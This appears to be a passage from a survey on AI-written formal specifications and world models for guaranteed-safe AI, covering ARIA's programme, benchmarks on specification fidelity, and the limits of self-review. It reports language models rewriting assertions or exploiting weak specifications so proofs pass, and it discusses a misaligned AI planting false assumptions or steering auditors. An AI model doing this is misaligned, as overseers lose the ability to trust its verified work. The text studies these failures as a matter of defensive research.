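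A more serious objection is that no one may be able to write an overapproximation that is both sound and informative. A formal model of a person that allows every possible reaction is sound, but no one can use it to prove that a piece of advice is harmless. For much the same reason, Ammann doesn't propose the approach for chatbots and sees it as better suited to power grids and supply chains.

Hatfield-Dodds also asks why supporters of guaranteed-safe AI plan to monitor a system in operation if they believe they have a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues do recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong. That is sensible engineering, but in recommending it they concede that the guarantee is conditional, which the word "guaranteed" tends to hide.

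### Models that nobody can assure

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) comes from the tradition of building aircraft and other critical systems, in which the people who vouch for a system must understand almost completely how it works and what could go wrong. Machine learning doesn't meet this standard. Engineers train a network on examples and hope it will handle similar cases correctly. They can't analyse the trained network in enough detail, and testing covers only a small fraction of the situations it might meet. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model that such a network builds.

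The objection's main example is a self-driving car, which uses cameras and other sensors to build a picture of the road as it drives. Nobody has time to check that picture before the car acts on it. The objection applies only partly to a formal model of a water tank, because someone can spend a week reviewing the text. But nobody can vouch for the text on the basis of its author, because the network that wrote it is as opaque as the one in the car.

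Bloomfield and Rushby allow that when the output is formal text, such as program code, an outside verifier may be able to prove it correct. That leaves open whether the specification captures what was intended, and the language model may have written the specification too.

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) raises the related concern that learned world models may predict well without containing the assumptions, causes and operating limits that a safety argument needs. For example, a system may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without capturing how a sudden drop in visibility would affect safety. This is a reason to prefer a formal model that people can read over a black-box simulator at level 1, but it doesn't show that the formal model's assumptions are right.

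As a remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby favour a simple guard with its own assured model. Automatic emergency braking, for example, needs a basic sensor such as radar and a model of how the vehicle moves. Engineers can assure it for a narrow task, such as avoiding forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour.

The equivalent for the tank would be an overflow pipe at 98 litres that can always carry away 10 litres a minute. It would then matter much less whether the language model wrote 1 minute or 3. Simple guards have drawbacks, though. An emergency brake may stop the car for a cardboard box or cause a rear-end collision. Power grids and supply chains, for which Ammann hopes to use formal models, may have no equivalent of the overflow pipe.

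### The appeal to universal assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to people who doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. Every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. Writing a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that regulators and outside experts can challenge them.

This reply works well against the regress, because a demand for certainty would rule out every other safety method too. Testers, for example, assume that conditions in use will resemble those in the tests. The reply works less well against shared mistakes and misaligned authors, where the objection is that the assumptions come from a source that shares something with the system under examination. A tester's assumptions may also be wrong, but the system being tested usually hasn't written them. And writing an assumption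 down helps only if someone with independent knowledge reads it.

They also argue that any AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be operating in a world that someone can model accurately. That may be true, but the AI may be the only one able to use that model. The argument doesn't show that people could read it, or that the AI would write it down honestly.

### ARIA's programme after the pivot

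ARIA's £59 million programme is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple's original thesis addressed the authorship problem by requiring human teams to audit the formal models, because these would be the "root of trust" for the certificate, and by requiring human review of every AI-written change to a formal model or specification. The plan also limited the AI systems that wrote the changes to roughly human level, while the system under the guarantee might be strongly superhuman, which answers part of the objection.

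A planned machine-learning track would have trained AI systems specifically for this work, including some to help scientists write world models. In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the track's main phase. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the capabilities the track was supposed to develop, so it made more sense to build better tools for those systems to use. According to Ammann, the programme moved the track's £18 million into tooling.

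The decision seems reasonable on its own terms, but it affects the circularity objection because a specialised author with limited abilities was part of the original safeguard. If general-purpose frontier models take over the work, the same kind of system, or even the same system, may be behind both the formal model and the controller. The tools then have to make up for some of the lost separation.

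Dalrymple expects proof checkers to give AI systems feedback that is harder to exploit than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This advantage holds as long as the AI can't also change the definition of a correct result.

Ammann later took over as director. According to ARIA's programme page, the programme dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes. It now concentrates on cybersecurity, where ARIA sees the most urgent need. That choice also makes the modelling problem easier, though ARIA gives other reasons for it, because a formal model of a program can follow the program's code closely, whereas one of a power grid has to describe equipment, weather and people. However, Fonseca and colleagues found that serious bugs can remain where verified software interacts with the network and the disk.

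The larger ambition remains. ARIA's *Funded projects* still describes theoretical work on sound overapproximations for a wide range of applications. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda.

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 is more cautious about AI authors than the original plan. Ammann assumes that AI can speed up formal work substantially without being "blindly trusted", but adds that the gain depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. Ammann lists this among the programme's open questions, along with whether to expect frontier models to remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

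### What an audit has to supply

Ammann wants a small human team to be able to steer, audit and trust the work of a much larger group of AI agents. The tools would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. This could make audits far more productive, since few people want to read thousands of lines of formal text in full.

Some such help is necessary because a full audit would otherwise take too long. Suppose that an AI writes a formal model with 5,000 assumptions, and that a reviewer needs 10 minutes to check each one against outside evidence. A full audit would take about 833 hours, or nearly 21 working weeks. If the AI revised the model every night, the reviewer would never finish auditing one version before the AI changed it.

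Reviewers could check a random sample of 250 of the 5,000 assumptions in about one working week. If 50 of the 5,000 were wrong, and the reviewers recognised every wrong assumption they saw, they would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. They would then know that the AI was unreliable and could look further. Sampling can therefore reveal widespread honest mistakes. But if the AI had deliberately planted a single false assumption, the chance of finding it would be only 5 percent, and anything the AI had left out could not appear in the sample.

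An AI assistant could direct reviewers to the riskiest assumptions, which would work much better than checking a random sample. But if the assistant is the language model that wrote the formal model, or one with the same misconceptions, it may direct them away from the mistake. A human signature would then make the review look more independent than it was, because the reviewers would have relied on an assistant prone to the same errors.

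Human audit can still break the circle if the reviewers have knowledge that didn't come from the model's author and can examine everything the claim depends on. For the tank, that means timing the valve and walking around the pipes, which one person can do in a morning. For a formal model of a national power grid, written mostly by AI and summarised by AI, reviewers may be able to do this only for selected parts. The guarantee for the rest depends on how reliable and honest the AI author is, even if the proof checker accepts the proof.

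## How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Published figures for how often language models get formal specifications right range from about 2 to 99 percent, mostly because researchers count different things.

Three rates should be kept separate. The acceptance rate is the share of AI-written programs that the verifier accepts, which can include programs with almost nothing to prove. The binding rate is the share in which the proof is tied to the stated requirement. For the function in the first section that should return the largest number in a list, this means the proof concerns a condition called "the result is the maximum". The fidelity rate is the share in which that condition also means what the person wanted. If the condition only requires a result of zero or more, like the weak condition in the first section, a program proved against it can count towards the first two rates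 but not the third.

Vempaty and colleagues proposed roughly this division, and call the three places where verification can fail "surfaces".

### Accepted, with little to prove

To show how far acceptance and binding can diverge, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for writing verified Python. In their reproduction, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 first wrote each program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They ran the method ten times on each of the 164 short problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1 percent.

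They then searched each accepted program for a postcondition, which states what must be true when the program finishes. A program passed if at least one of its postconditions mentioned a condition defined in the separate specification file. 1.9 percent passed, 3.4 percent had postconditions but none that did this, and 94.7 percent had no postcondition.

Dafny accepted 99 percent of the programs, but about 98 percent of the accepted programs failed the binding check. On two larger sets of problems, Dafny accepted 97.2 and 92.2 percent of the programs, and 2.7 and 2.3 percent of the accepted programs, respectively, passed the check.

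These numbers are very weak evidence of how well Opus 4.7 writes specifications, because nobody asked it to write any. The prompt, copied from the earlier method, contains an example that has no postcondition and states the expected results as tests. Dafny assumes these tests are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Opus 4.7 followed the example, so Dafny still proved that the programs terminate, among other things, but had no general statement about their answers to prove.

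The check is also crude. It rejects a good postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" if the author wrote it directly into the program, and it accepts a named condition that is always true. Vempaty and colleagues say that failing the check doesn't make a proof vacuous. Their result is a good reason to distrust acceptance rates, but it doesn't show that 98 percent of AI-written proofs are vacuous. In their own pipeline, which does ask for specifications, about 27 percent of accepted components failed the check before they began enforcing it. That figure may be more typical, but they say it is an estimate that still has to be confirmed against the original records.

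### Proving an altered statement

A language model can also change the requirement itself, so that the specification no longer matches the original. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 630 C programs, each containing an assertion to prove. Xu and colleagues asked 15 open-source language models to add the annotations that the verifier Frama-C needs, such as loop invariants, which describe what stays true each time a loop repeats. They call an answer unfaithful if the language model changed the program or the assertion, which they detect by comparing the parsed code before and after.

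In one case, the assertion required every element of an array to be zero. The language model replaced it with a statement that allows a 1 in positions above roughly 16 million. The array has fewer than 100,000 elements, so the two statements are equivalent for this array. But the language model hadn't proved that. It had rewritten the assertion to match the code, and the verifier accepted the easier version.

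The language models altered between 9 and 63 percent of their answers on programs from before 2025, and between 18 and 73 percent on newer programs from a 2025 verification competition. Both ends of the newer range came from Qwen3-32B, which altered 73 percent of its answers when it answered directly and 18 percent when it reasoned first.

Discarding the altered answers lowers the measured success rate by about 20 percent in relative terms. For language models answering directly on the older programs, for example, average first-attempt success fell from 23.7 to 17.9 percent. Many of the alterations were harmless in practice, such as replacing a global variable with a macro. An automatic comparison of the code can block every alteration, but it can't show whether the original assertion was the right one to prove.

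### Testing what a specification means

To measure the fidelity of an AI-written specification, researchers need a reference to compare it with. In *VERINA*, the earlier baseline, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) wrote or reviewed reference specifications for 189 programming tasks in Lean. They count a specification as right if it accepts no incorrect program (soundness) and rejects no correct one (completeness). Their evaluator tries to prove that the AI-written version agrees with the reference, and uses test cases if it finds no proof. OpenAI's o3, the best language model they tested, got 52.3 percent of specifications right in one attempt. It wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks and found a valid proof for 4.9 percent.

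Reference specifications take a lot of work to write. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by turning the AI-written specification into a program and running it on examples. Its 581 problems come from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where competitors can try to break each other's solutions with tricky inputs. AI agents wrote the specifications for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust.

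Suppose a program must find the first position of 20 in the sorted list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, the right answer is 1. A specification that requires only that the position contain a 20 would also accept 3, so a program that returns 3 could pass verification. Another specification might require every number to be larger than the one before, which would exclude this valid list. The tests check for both kinds of error.

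Agarwal and colleagues test whether a specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, and whether it rejects invalid inputs and incorrect outputs. Each problem has more than 200 such tests on average, and a specification that fails any of them counts as wrong. With a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8 percent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 percent. Three open-source language models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 percent, and many of their failures were specifications that didn't compile.

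The difference between o3's 52 percent and Gemini's 78 percent isn't a reliable measure of progress, because the tasks and formal languages differ. Gemini could also run the verifier on sample cases and revise its work, while o3 had a single attempt.

The tests for things a specification should reject lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score substantially. Without them it would have scored 76.6 percent, so for nearly a fifth of the problems it wrote a specification that accepted everything it should but also something it shouldn't. More tests generally meant lower scores, although the effect levelled off. A pass rate of 77.8 percent is an upper estimate of fidelity, because a specification can pass every test and still be wrong on an untested input.

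The share of proofs that would give false assurance may be lower than the 22 percent failure rate. A specification that fails to compile can't launder an error, and one that rejects correct outputs will usually make the proof fail. The dangerous specifications are those that accept wrong outputs and those that exclude valid inputs, because the proof then doesn't cover how the program handles those inputs. The pass rate doesn't distinguish these errors from the harmless ones.

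Better programming ability may not prevent wrong specifications. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had a single correct output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The model solved 153 of them when asked for Python code instead, so it could evidently work out what those problems required but failed to state it formally. When asked to judge its own specifications, it also approved 49 of 191 that compiled but were wrong.

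### When the proof succeeds and the program is wrong

The fidelity rates above cover only the specifications. For error laundering, the more relevant figure is how often a whole pipeline produces a valid proof of a wrong program.

Vempaty and colleagues come close to measuring how often AI-written specifications are wrong. In their pipeline, Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification, the program and the proof, and every verified component has to pass the binding check. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests. On a second set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) failed. Wrong specifications are an obvious possible cause, but the translation from Dafny to Rust or the tests themselves could also be at fault, and the paper doesn't separate these causes.

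The remaining 1,316 programs in the second set passed their tests, but only 535 of them, about 41 percent, also passed the benchmark's checks on the specifications. The other specifications had detectable faults, even though their programs looked right. These faults do little harm as long as nobody changes the program. If an AI agent later rewrites it and relies on the same specification to catch mistakes, some mistakes will get through.

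### Specifications that copy the bug

An AI-written specification can be too weak, which is a common worry, but it can also be precise and wrong in the same way as the program. Suppose a shop promises a discount on orders of $50 or more, and the program gives it only on orders above $50. The program would pass verification against a weak specification that requires only that the discount is never negative. It would also pass against a precise specification that copies the bug by requiring the discount only on orders above $50.

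*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for both kinds of error. The researchers gave a language model 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, each with its written requirement, without saying that the programs were faulty. Since every program was wrong, a faithful specification should have made verification fail. The table shows the results for each language model.

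| Language model | Faithful | Wrong, but program rejected | Misled, program accepted | Too weak, program accepted | Unclassified | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 103 | 48 | 35 | 82 | 413 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 | 156 | 27 | 6 | 303 | 176 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 | 109 | 36 | 33 | 116 | 390 |

About a quarter of the programs got a demonstrably faithful specification. Frama-C accepted 83 faulty programs with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 69 with DeepSeek's and 33 with GPT-5.5's. These counts are between 4 and 9 percent of the total. Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three language models, though only slightly for DeepSeek.

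The labels are approximate. Wang and colleagues assigned them automatically from test runs, and agreement with human analysts was moderate. The rule for "misled" is also a little odd. It applies when the faulty program passes verification but enough of its test runs violate the specification. Once Frama-C has proved that a program meets a specification, only inputs that the specification excludes should produce violations. Some of the "misled" specifications may therefore exclude the inputs that trigger the bug, which also gives false assurance, but in a different way.

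The human analysts' labels are better evidence on this point. In samples of 50 specifications from each language model, they labeled 48 as misled and 27 as weak in total, with more misled than weak for every model. The real gap could still be small, but copying the bug is clearly a common way to fail.

In experiments with correct programs, Wang and colleagues found that Frama-C could prove 22.7 percent of the specifications when the language model was given only the program, and 18.5 percent when it was also given the requirement. In one problem, the requirement defines a diamond of cells step by step, each time adding all the cells that touch the sides of the previous diamond. The program calculates the number of cells with a direct formula. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the specification, and Frama-C proved it immediately. Given the requirement as well, GPT-5.5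 wrote a step-by-step definition, and Frama-C couldn't prove that the formula matched it.

The specification written from the requirement is more informative, but a pipeline that keeps whatever verifies will keep the one copied from the code. That copy would have verified just as easily if the code's formula had been wrong.

Letting the language model revise its specification helped overall, but less reliably when the program was faulty. With a method that starts from the requirement alone, adding rounds of revision raised the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 220 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 for DeepSeek, but lowered it from 256 to 251 for GPT-5.5.

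Wang and colleagues turned off the language models' reasoning mode. Xu and colleagues found that this mode makes a large difference on a similar task, so models that reason before answering would probably do better than these figures suggest.

### Lean proofs and written arguments

*Lean-GAP* (2026) cites FormalMATH, a mathematics benchmark in which a check on meaning rejected 60.7 percent of the Lean statements that had valid syntax. The 39.3 percent that passed is close to the result of Shashank's hardware study, where 45 percent of the formalizations were faithful.

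The most prominent dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published a paper proving that solutions to the equations can blow up in finite time, along with a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) dispute whether the Lean proof follows the written argument closely enough to show that the argument is correct. They agree that the formal statement Lean checked is proved, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

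Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches in detail. In one lemma, the paper controls a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. In another step, the Lean proof uses a different method to bound the effect of pressure and gets a different bound. They present GPT-6 Astra's analysis of both mismatches alongside their own, and note that such comparisons require careful, time-consuming manual checking.

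A much simpler example shows how a mismatch can hide an error. They gave the chatbot a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$, and a proof that wrongly factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. When asked to write this proof in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the Lean version compiled might conclude that the original proof was sound.

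How much this matters depends on what people want from the proof. OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalizations of the papers' "results". If that means the main theorems, the intermediate steps can differ from those in the papers without being defective, and a mathematician who only wants to know whether the equations blow up has the answer. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative lemma elsewhere can't treat it as verified by the Lean results that Bastounis and colleagues examined, because those results establish something weaker.

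Bastounis and colleagues also argue that perfect translation is impossible in principle. Imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials, in which polynomial number $e$ has variables $n$ and $x_1, \dots, x_k$. For a given $n$, there may or may not be natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ that make the polynomial equal zero. The author defines $n_e$ as the smallest $n$ for which there are none, sets $r_e = 1/(n_e+1)$, and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

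The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if $n_e$ exists. If the polynomial is $x_1 + x_2 - n$, then every $n$ has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so $n_e$ does not exist. Lean still accepts a natural-looking translation. Its function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set, so the translation sets $n_e = 0$ and $r_e = 1$ without warning.

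Results related to Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, imply that for $k \ge 9$ no program can determine for every $e$ whether $n_e$ exists. This would hold even if the program could solve the halting problem, that is, decide whether any given program eventually stops. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to problems arbitrarily high in the hierarchy of undecidable problems, and conclude informally that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem.

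The argument assumes that a single translator must give the right verdict on every possible text, and that a text about a number that doesn't exist has no faithful translation. A practical translator can refuse when it isn't sure, ask the author to prove that $n_e$ exists, or write the condition explicitly, as "if $n_e$ exists, then". The same reply applied to Rice's theorem in the previous section. The result rules out a perfect translator but doesn't show how often a real one errs on ordinary texts.

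In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The project had checked the translations for fidelity, mainly with other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. The project claimed to have formalized 56 percent of one book's target statements, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry translation had apparently proved only what was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. These comments cover individual books and don't give an error rate for the whole collection.

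### Rules for AI agents

AI already writes some of the formal rules that people use to check AI. In guardrail systems such as ShieldAgent and VeriGuard, both from 2025, a language model turns written policies into formal rules for AI agents. A checker then tests an agent's proposed actions against those rules, and the system blocks any that break them.

In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) had an AI system turn a written description of bank transfers into formal contracts, which state when each operation is allowed and what it does. The description required the paying account to belong to the paying user. The AI-written contract named a user and an account but never linked them, so it allowed a transfer out of an account the user didn't own.

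Farchi also had a proof that transfers never change the total money in the bank. The proof remained valid, because taking money from the wrong person doesn't change the total. A human review caught the omission. If nobody had caught it and the bank had used the contract as a guardrail, an AI agent could have emptied a stranger's account while complying with every rule.

We can't tell from this one worked example how often such omissions occur. We can't tell from the benchmarks in this section either, because they use programming problems, hardware documentation and mathematics, where requirements are usually more precise than in a company policy. A policy such as "Don't share customer data without a good reason" has no single correct translation into logic.

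A guardrail's overall score is a poor measure of how often its specification is wrong. If a harmful action gets through, the language model may have left out a rule, the system may have applied a correct rule to the wrong facts, or the policy itself may never have covered the action. A guardrail can also block a harmful action because of a rule unrelated to the harm.

The method Agarwal and colleagues used for programs would separate these cases fairly well. People who know the policy would label a set of actions as allowed or forbidden, with all the relevant facts supplied, and researchers would run the AI-written rules on the same actions. Errors would then have to come from the rules or the labels. The set would need many forbidden actions that resemble allowed ones, because GPT-5.3-Codex's score was much higher before the tests included things a specification should reject.

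### From short programs to world models

Nearly all of these figures come from small problems with clear requirements. Wang and colleagues point out that contest problems are usually more detailed and less ambiguous than industrial requirements. Agarwal and colleagues note that each of their tasks fits in a single file. A world model of a power grid would be far larger, and much of what it has to describe might not be written down anywhere.

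The more parts a world model has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Suppose a world model had ten parts, each as hard to specify as one of the Codeforces problems, and an AI system got each part right 77.8 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, all ten parts would be right in only about 8 percent of world models. That figure would be higher if errors tended to occur together, or if the language models were better. The specification benchmarks tested earlier systems than GPT-6 Astra, which Bastounis and colleagues were already using in October 2026, so the exact percentages will soon be out of date.

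The lack of a reference answer is harder to overcome. A contest problem comes with correct outputs, and on Codeforces hundreds of people may have tried to break the solutions. A grid operator has records of how the grid has behaved, but few or none of the rare combinations of failures that a safety guarantee is supposed to cover. If an AI system leaves one of those combinations out of the world model, there may be no test that would detect the omission, and researchers would count the model as correct.

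Some of the findings probably carry over to world models. The language models often wrote specifications that allowed too much, and some copied errors from the material they were given. An AI system that writes a world model from manuals and engineering drawings could easily copy an error in the same way if a drawing is out of date. It would also have to decide which real-world events are possible, a problem the contest tasks mostly avoid because their requirements list the permitted inputs.

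## What language models miss when they check their own formal work

Most tools let a language model draft a formal statement, show it an error message or a critique, and have it revise until some check accepts the result. This loop can catch a fidelity error only if the feedback includes information about what the statement was supposed to mean.

Suppose the language model describing the water tank makes three mistakes. It leaves out a bracket, compares litres with minutes, and writes that the valve closes within 1 minute when the manual gives 3. The parser rejects the missing bracket. If the formal language keeps track of units, its type checker rejects the comparison. Neither program catches the wrong closing time, because "1 minute" is valid formal text.

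### What an error message can repair

A verifier receives only the formal text, so it gives the same message whether that text correctly translates one requirement or mistranslates another. The message can still help indirectly, because a language model may have understood the requirement and only failed to write valid code.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proving them. In a single attempt, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted their syntax and types, and 45 of those passed a check on meaning. When GPT-5.2 could run Lean and revise after each error message, 203 compiled and 127 passed. Feedback nearly tripled the number of statements that passed, but it also raised the number that compiled and failed the check from 9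 to 76.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the statements, and a statement passed only if both scored it at least 9 out of 10. They were somewhat too strict. When GPT-5.2 also had a library search and a specialised translator, the two judges rejected 67 compiled statements, and a majority of human reviewers agreed with 54 of those rejections.

One of those 54 came from a theorem that a non-empty set of square matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. A mathematician takes the mention of inverses to mean that every matrix in the set has one. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions but doesn't contain the identity. The formal statement is false, but it compiles. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so such errors aren't easy for people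 to spot either.

With Lean feedback available, 82.9 percent of runs that took one or two steps ended in a statement that passed, compared with 11.5 percent of runs that took 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements probably take more steps, so the revisions may not have caused all of the decline. But each repair also gives the language model another chance to replace something it can't express with something it can.

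### Revising until the proof passes

A language model can make more kinds of mistakes when a proof fails. If the tank's formal model has the right closing time, the verifier returns a counterexample in which the tank overflows. The language model can respond by lowering the controller's threshold, changing the closing time to 1 minute, or raising the limit in the specification to 120 litres. Any of these changes makes the proof succeed, and the counterexample doesn't show which one is legitimate. A language model instructed only to get the proof accepted has no reason to prefer lowering the threshold.

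A language model can exploit an existing fault in a specification without editing anything. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a case in which a language model had to sort a list and remove duplicates, and wrote a program that always returns an empty list, like the one in the first section's sorting example. This specification did mention the original items, but it required an item to be in the result exactly when it is in the original list and appears once in the result. If the result is empty, both halves of that condition are false for every item, so the condition holds and the proof checker accepted the program.

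Some tools weaken specifications by design. AutoSpec has a language model propose annotations for a program, then deletes those that fail verification. *Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion* (2025) gives the example of a loop that counts *x* down from an input *c*. AutoSpec proposed the useful statement that *x* never falls below zero, but deleted it because the proof requires *c* to be at least zero and AutoSpec hadn't yet written that condition. The verifier then couldn't prove that the function returns *c*, so an assertion in the program failed verification and made the problem visible. Without the assertion, the verifier might have accepted the weaker specification that remained.

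Language models don't always take such shortcuts. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that they preserved the intended behaviour in 92 percent of the conditions on inputs and results, though only 31.4 percent of the functions passed verification. Most of the language models in LiveFMBench had a much worse record of preserving the intended behaviour.

### Asking the author to review its own work

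Since a verifier can't check what a statement means, in many pipelines the language model that wrote the statement also reviews it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Researchers have since tried to find out why.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates errors that a language model can't recognise from errors that it could recognise but doesn't correct. Tsui put the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the language model's own unfinished reply, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. For 14 open-source language models without a reasoning mode, the success rate was on average 64.5 percent lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the language model's own reply.

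*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) quotes this number as a failure rate, but it is the relative gap between two success rates. For example, if a language model recovers from 60 percent of the errors in users' messages and from 21 percent of the same errors in its own replies, the gap is 65 percent, because 21 is 65 percent less than 60.

Training seems to cause much of the gap. The usual fine-tuning data contains almost no examples of a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89 percent, and reasoning models had little or no gap. But Tsui had planted most of these errors. When Tsui showed language models their own errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Showing a formalizer its own specification as a stranger's work is easy and may help a little, but these results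 suggest that most real mistakes would remain.

Language models also repeat some mistakes every time they are asked the same question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked language models trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to every question a model got wrong. They call an error self-consistent if all 15 samples repeat the wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

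Tan and colleagues then tested a detector that treats disagreement among samples as a sign of error. Given one wrong and one right answer, the detector rated the wrong one as more suspicious 82 to 92 percent of the time if the errors varied, but only 36 to 54 percent of the time if they were self-consistent, which is no better than guessing. Asking the language model whether its own answer was true worked somewhat better, at 53 to 75 percent. The tests used short factual questions and fairly old language models, so the numbers may not carry over to formal specifications. If the pattern does, an engineer who samples 15 formal models of the tank from one language model and finds "1 minute" in all of them has learned very little about whether that value is correct.

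*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether a language model applies a concept the same way when it writes and when it evaluates. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to answer it. Agreement varied widely across 10 language models and 491 concepts.

A language model can agree with itself when it reviews its own work and still be wrong. For example, a formalizer that reads the wrong line of the manual both when writing and when reviewing is perfectly consistent. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared consistency scores with a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, the more consistent language models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam benchmark. The relationship held only across language models. Within a single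 model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. Because the comparison covered only ten language models, and one of the twelve tests accounted for much of the effect, it is weak evidence that consistency makes things worse, but better evidence that consistency doesn't make a language model reliable.

### What an approval is worth

Brilliant treats a reviewer's approval as evidence, which can be weighed with Bayes' rule:

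$$\text{odds after approval} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If a reviewer approves 99 percent of wrong statements, its approval raises the odds that a statement is right by at most about 1 percent, because even a reviewer that approves every right statement would approve right statements only 1/0.99 times as often as wrong ones. Repeating the review doesn't help if every repetition almost always misses the same kind of error.

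Real self-review can be much better than that. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote about 336 correct specifications and 191 wrong ones, and its own review approved only 49 of the wrong ones. If it approved every correct one, the review would cut the share of wrong specifications from 36 percent to 13 percent. A second review would bring the share below 4 percent if it missed errors independently of the first, but would leave it at 13 percent if it missed the same errors.

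Self-review becomes less reliable if the author can keep revising until the reviewer approves. Suppose every version is wrong, and the reviewer has an independent 26 percent chance of approving each one. More than three quarters of the time, the reviewer will approve one of the first five versions. Unless someone has kept the rejected versions, that approval looks the same as approval on the first attempt.

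Brilliant recommends reviewing in a fresh session, where the language model can't see the reasoning that led to the mistake. This removes one reason for the reviewer to repeat the error, but the reviewer is still a language model with the same training.

### Translating back into ordinary language

Back-translation also hides the requirement during part of the review. One language model describes the formal statement in ordinary language without seeing the requirement, and another compares this description with the requirement. Amster and colleagues built claimcheck on this principle. In one of their examples, a function should remove the first item of a list, but its formal contract specifies removing the last. The first model described the result as containing everything except the last item, and the second flagged the conflict. If the first model had seen the requirement, it might have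 described the contract as if it matched.

Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four formal languages. Some pairs contained a planted error, such as a changed number. In about a third of the pairs, they rewrote the formal statement without changing its meaning, so a judge couldn't do well just by noticing edits. They scored each approach by averaging its accuracy on faithful pairs and its accuracy on faulty ones. Direct comparison by a single language model scored 80 to 84 percent, and back-translation scored 88 to 93 percent.

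Part of that gain came from hints about harmless rewrites and common errors, which also helped direct comparison. The rest came mostly from fewer false alarms. The false-acceptance rate, the share of faulty statements that a check approves, matters more for error laundering. With the same hints, back-translation had a lower false-acceptance rate than direct comparison in Dafny (5.5 versus 7.7 percent) but a higher one in Lean (11.6 versus 4.1 percent). If a pipeline switched to back-translation for Lean, its reviewers would be interrupted less often, but nearly three times as many faulty statements would get through.

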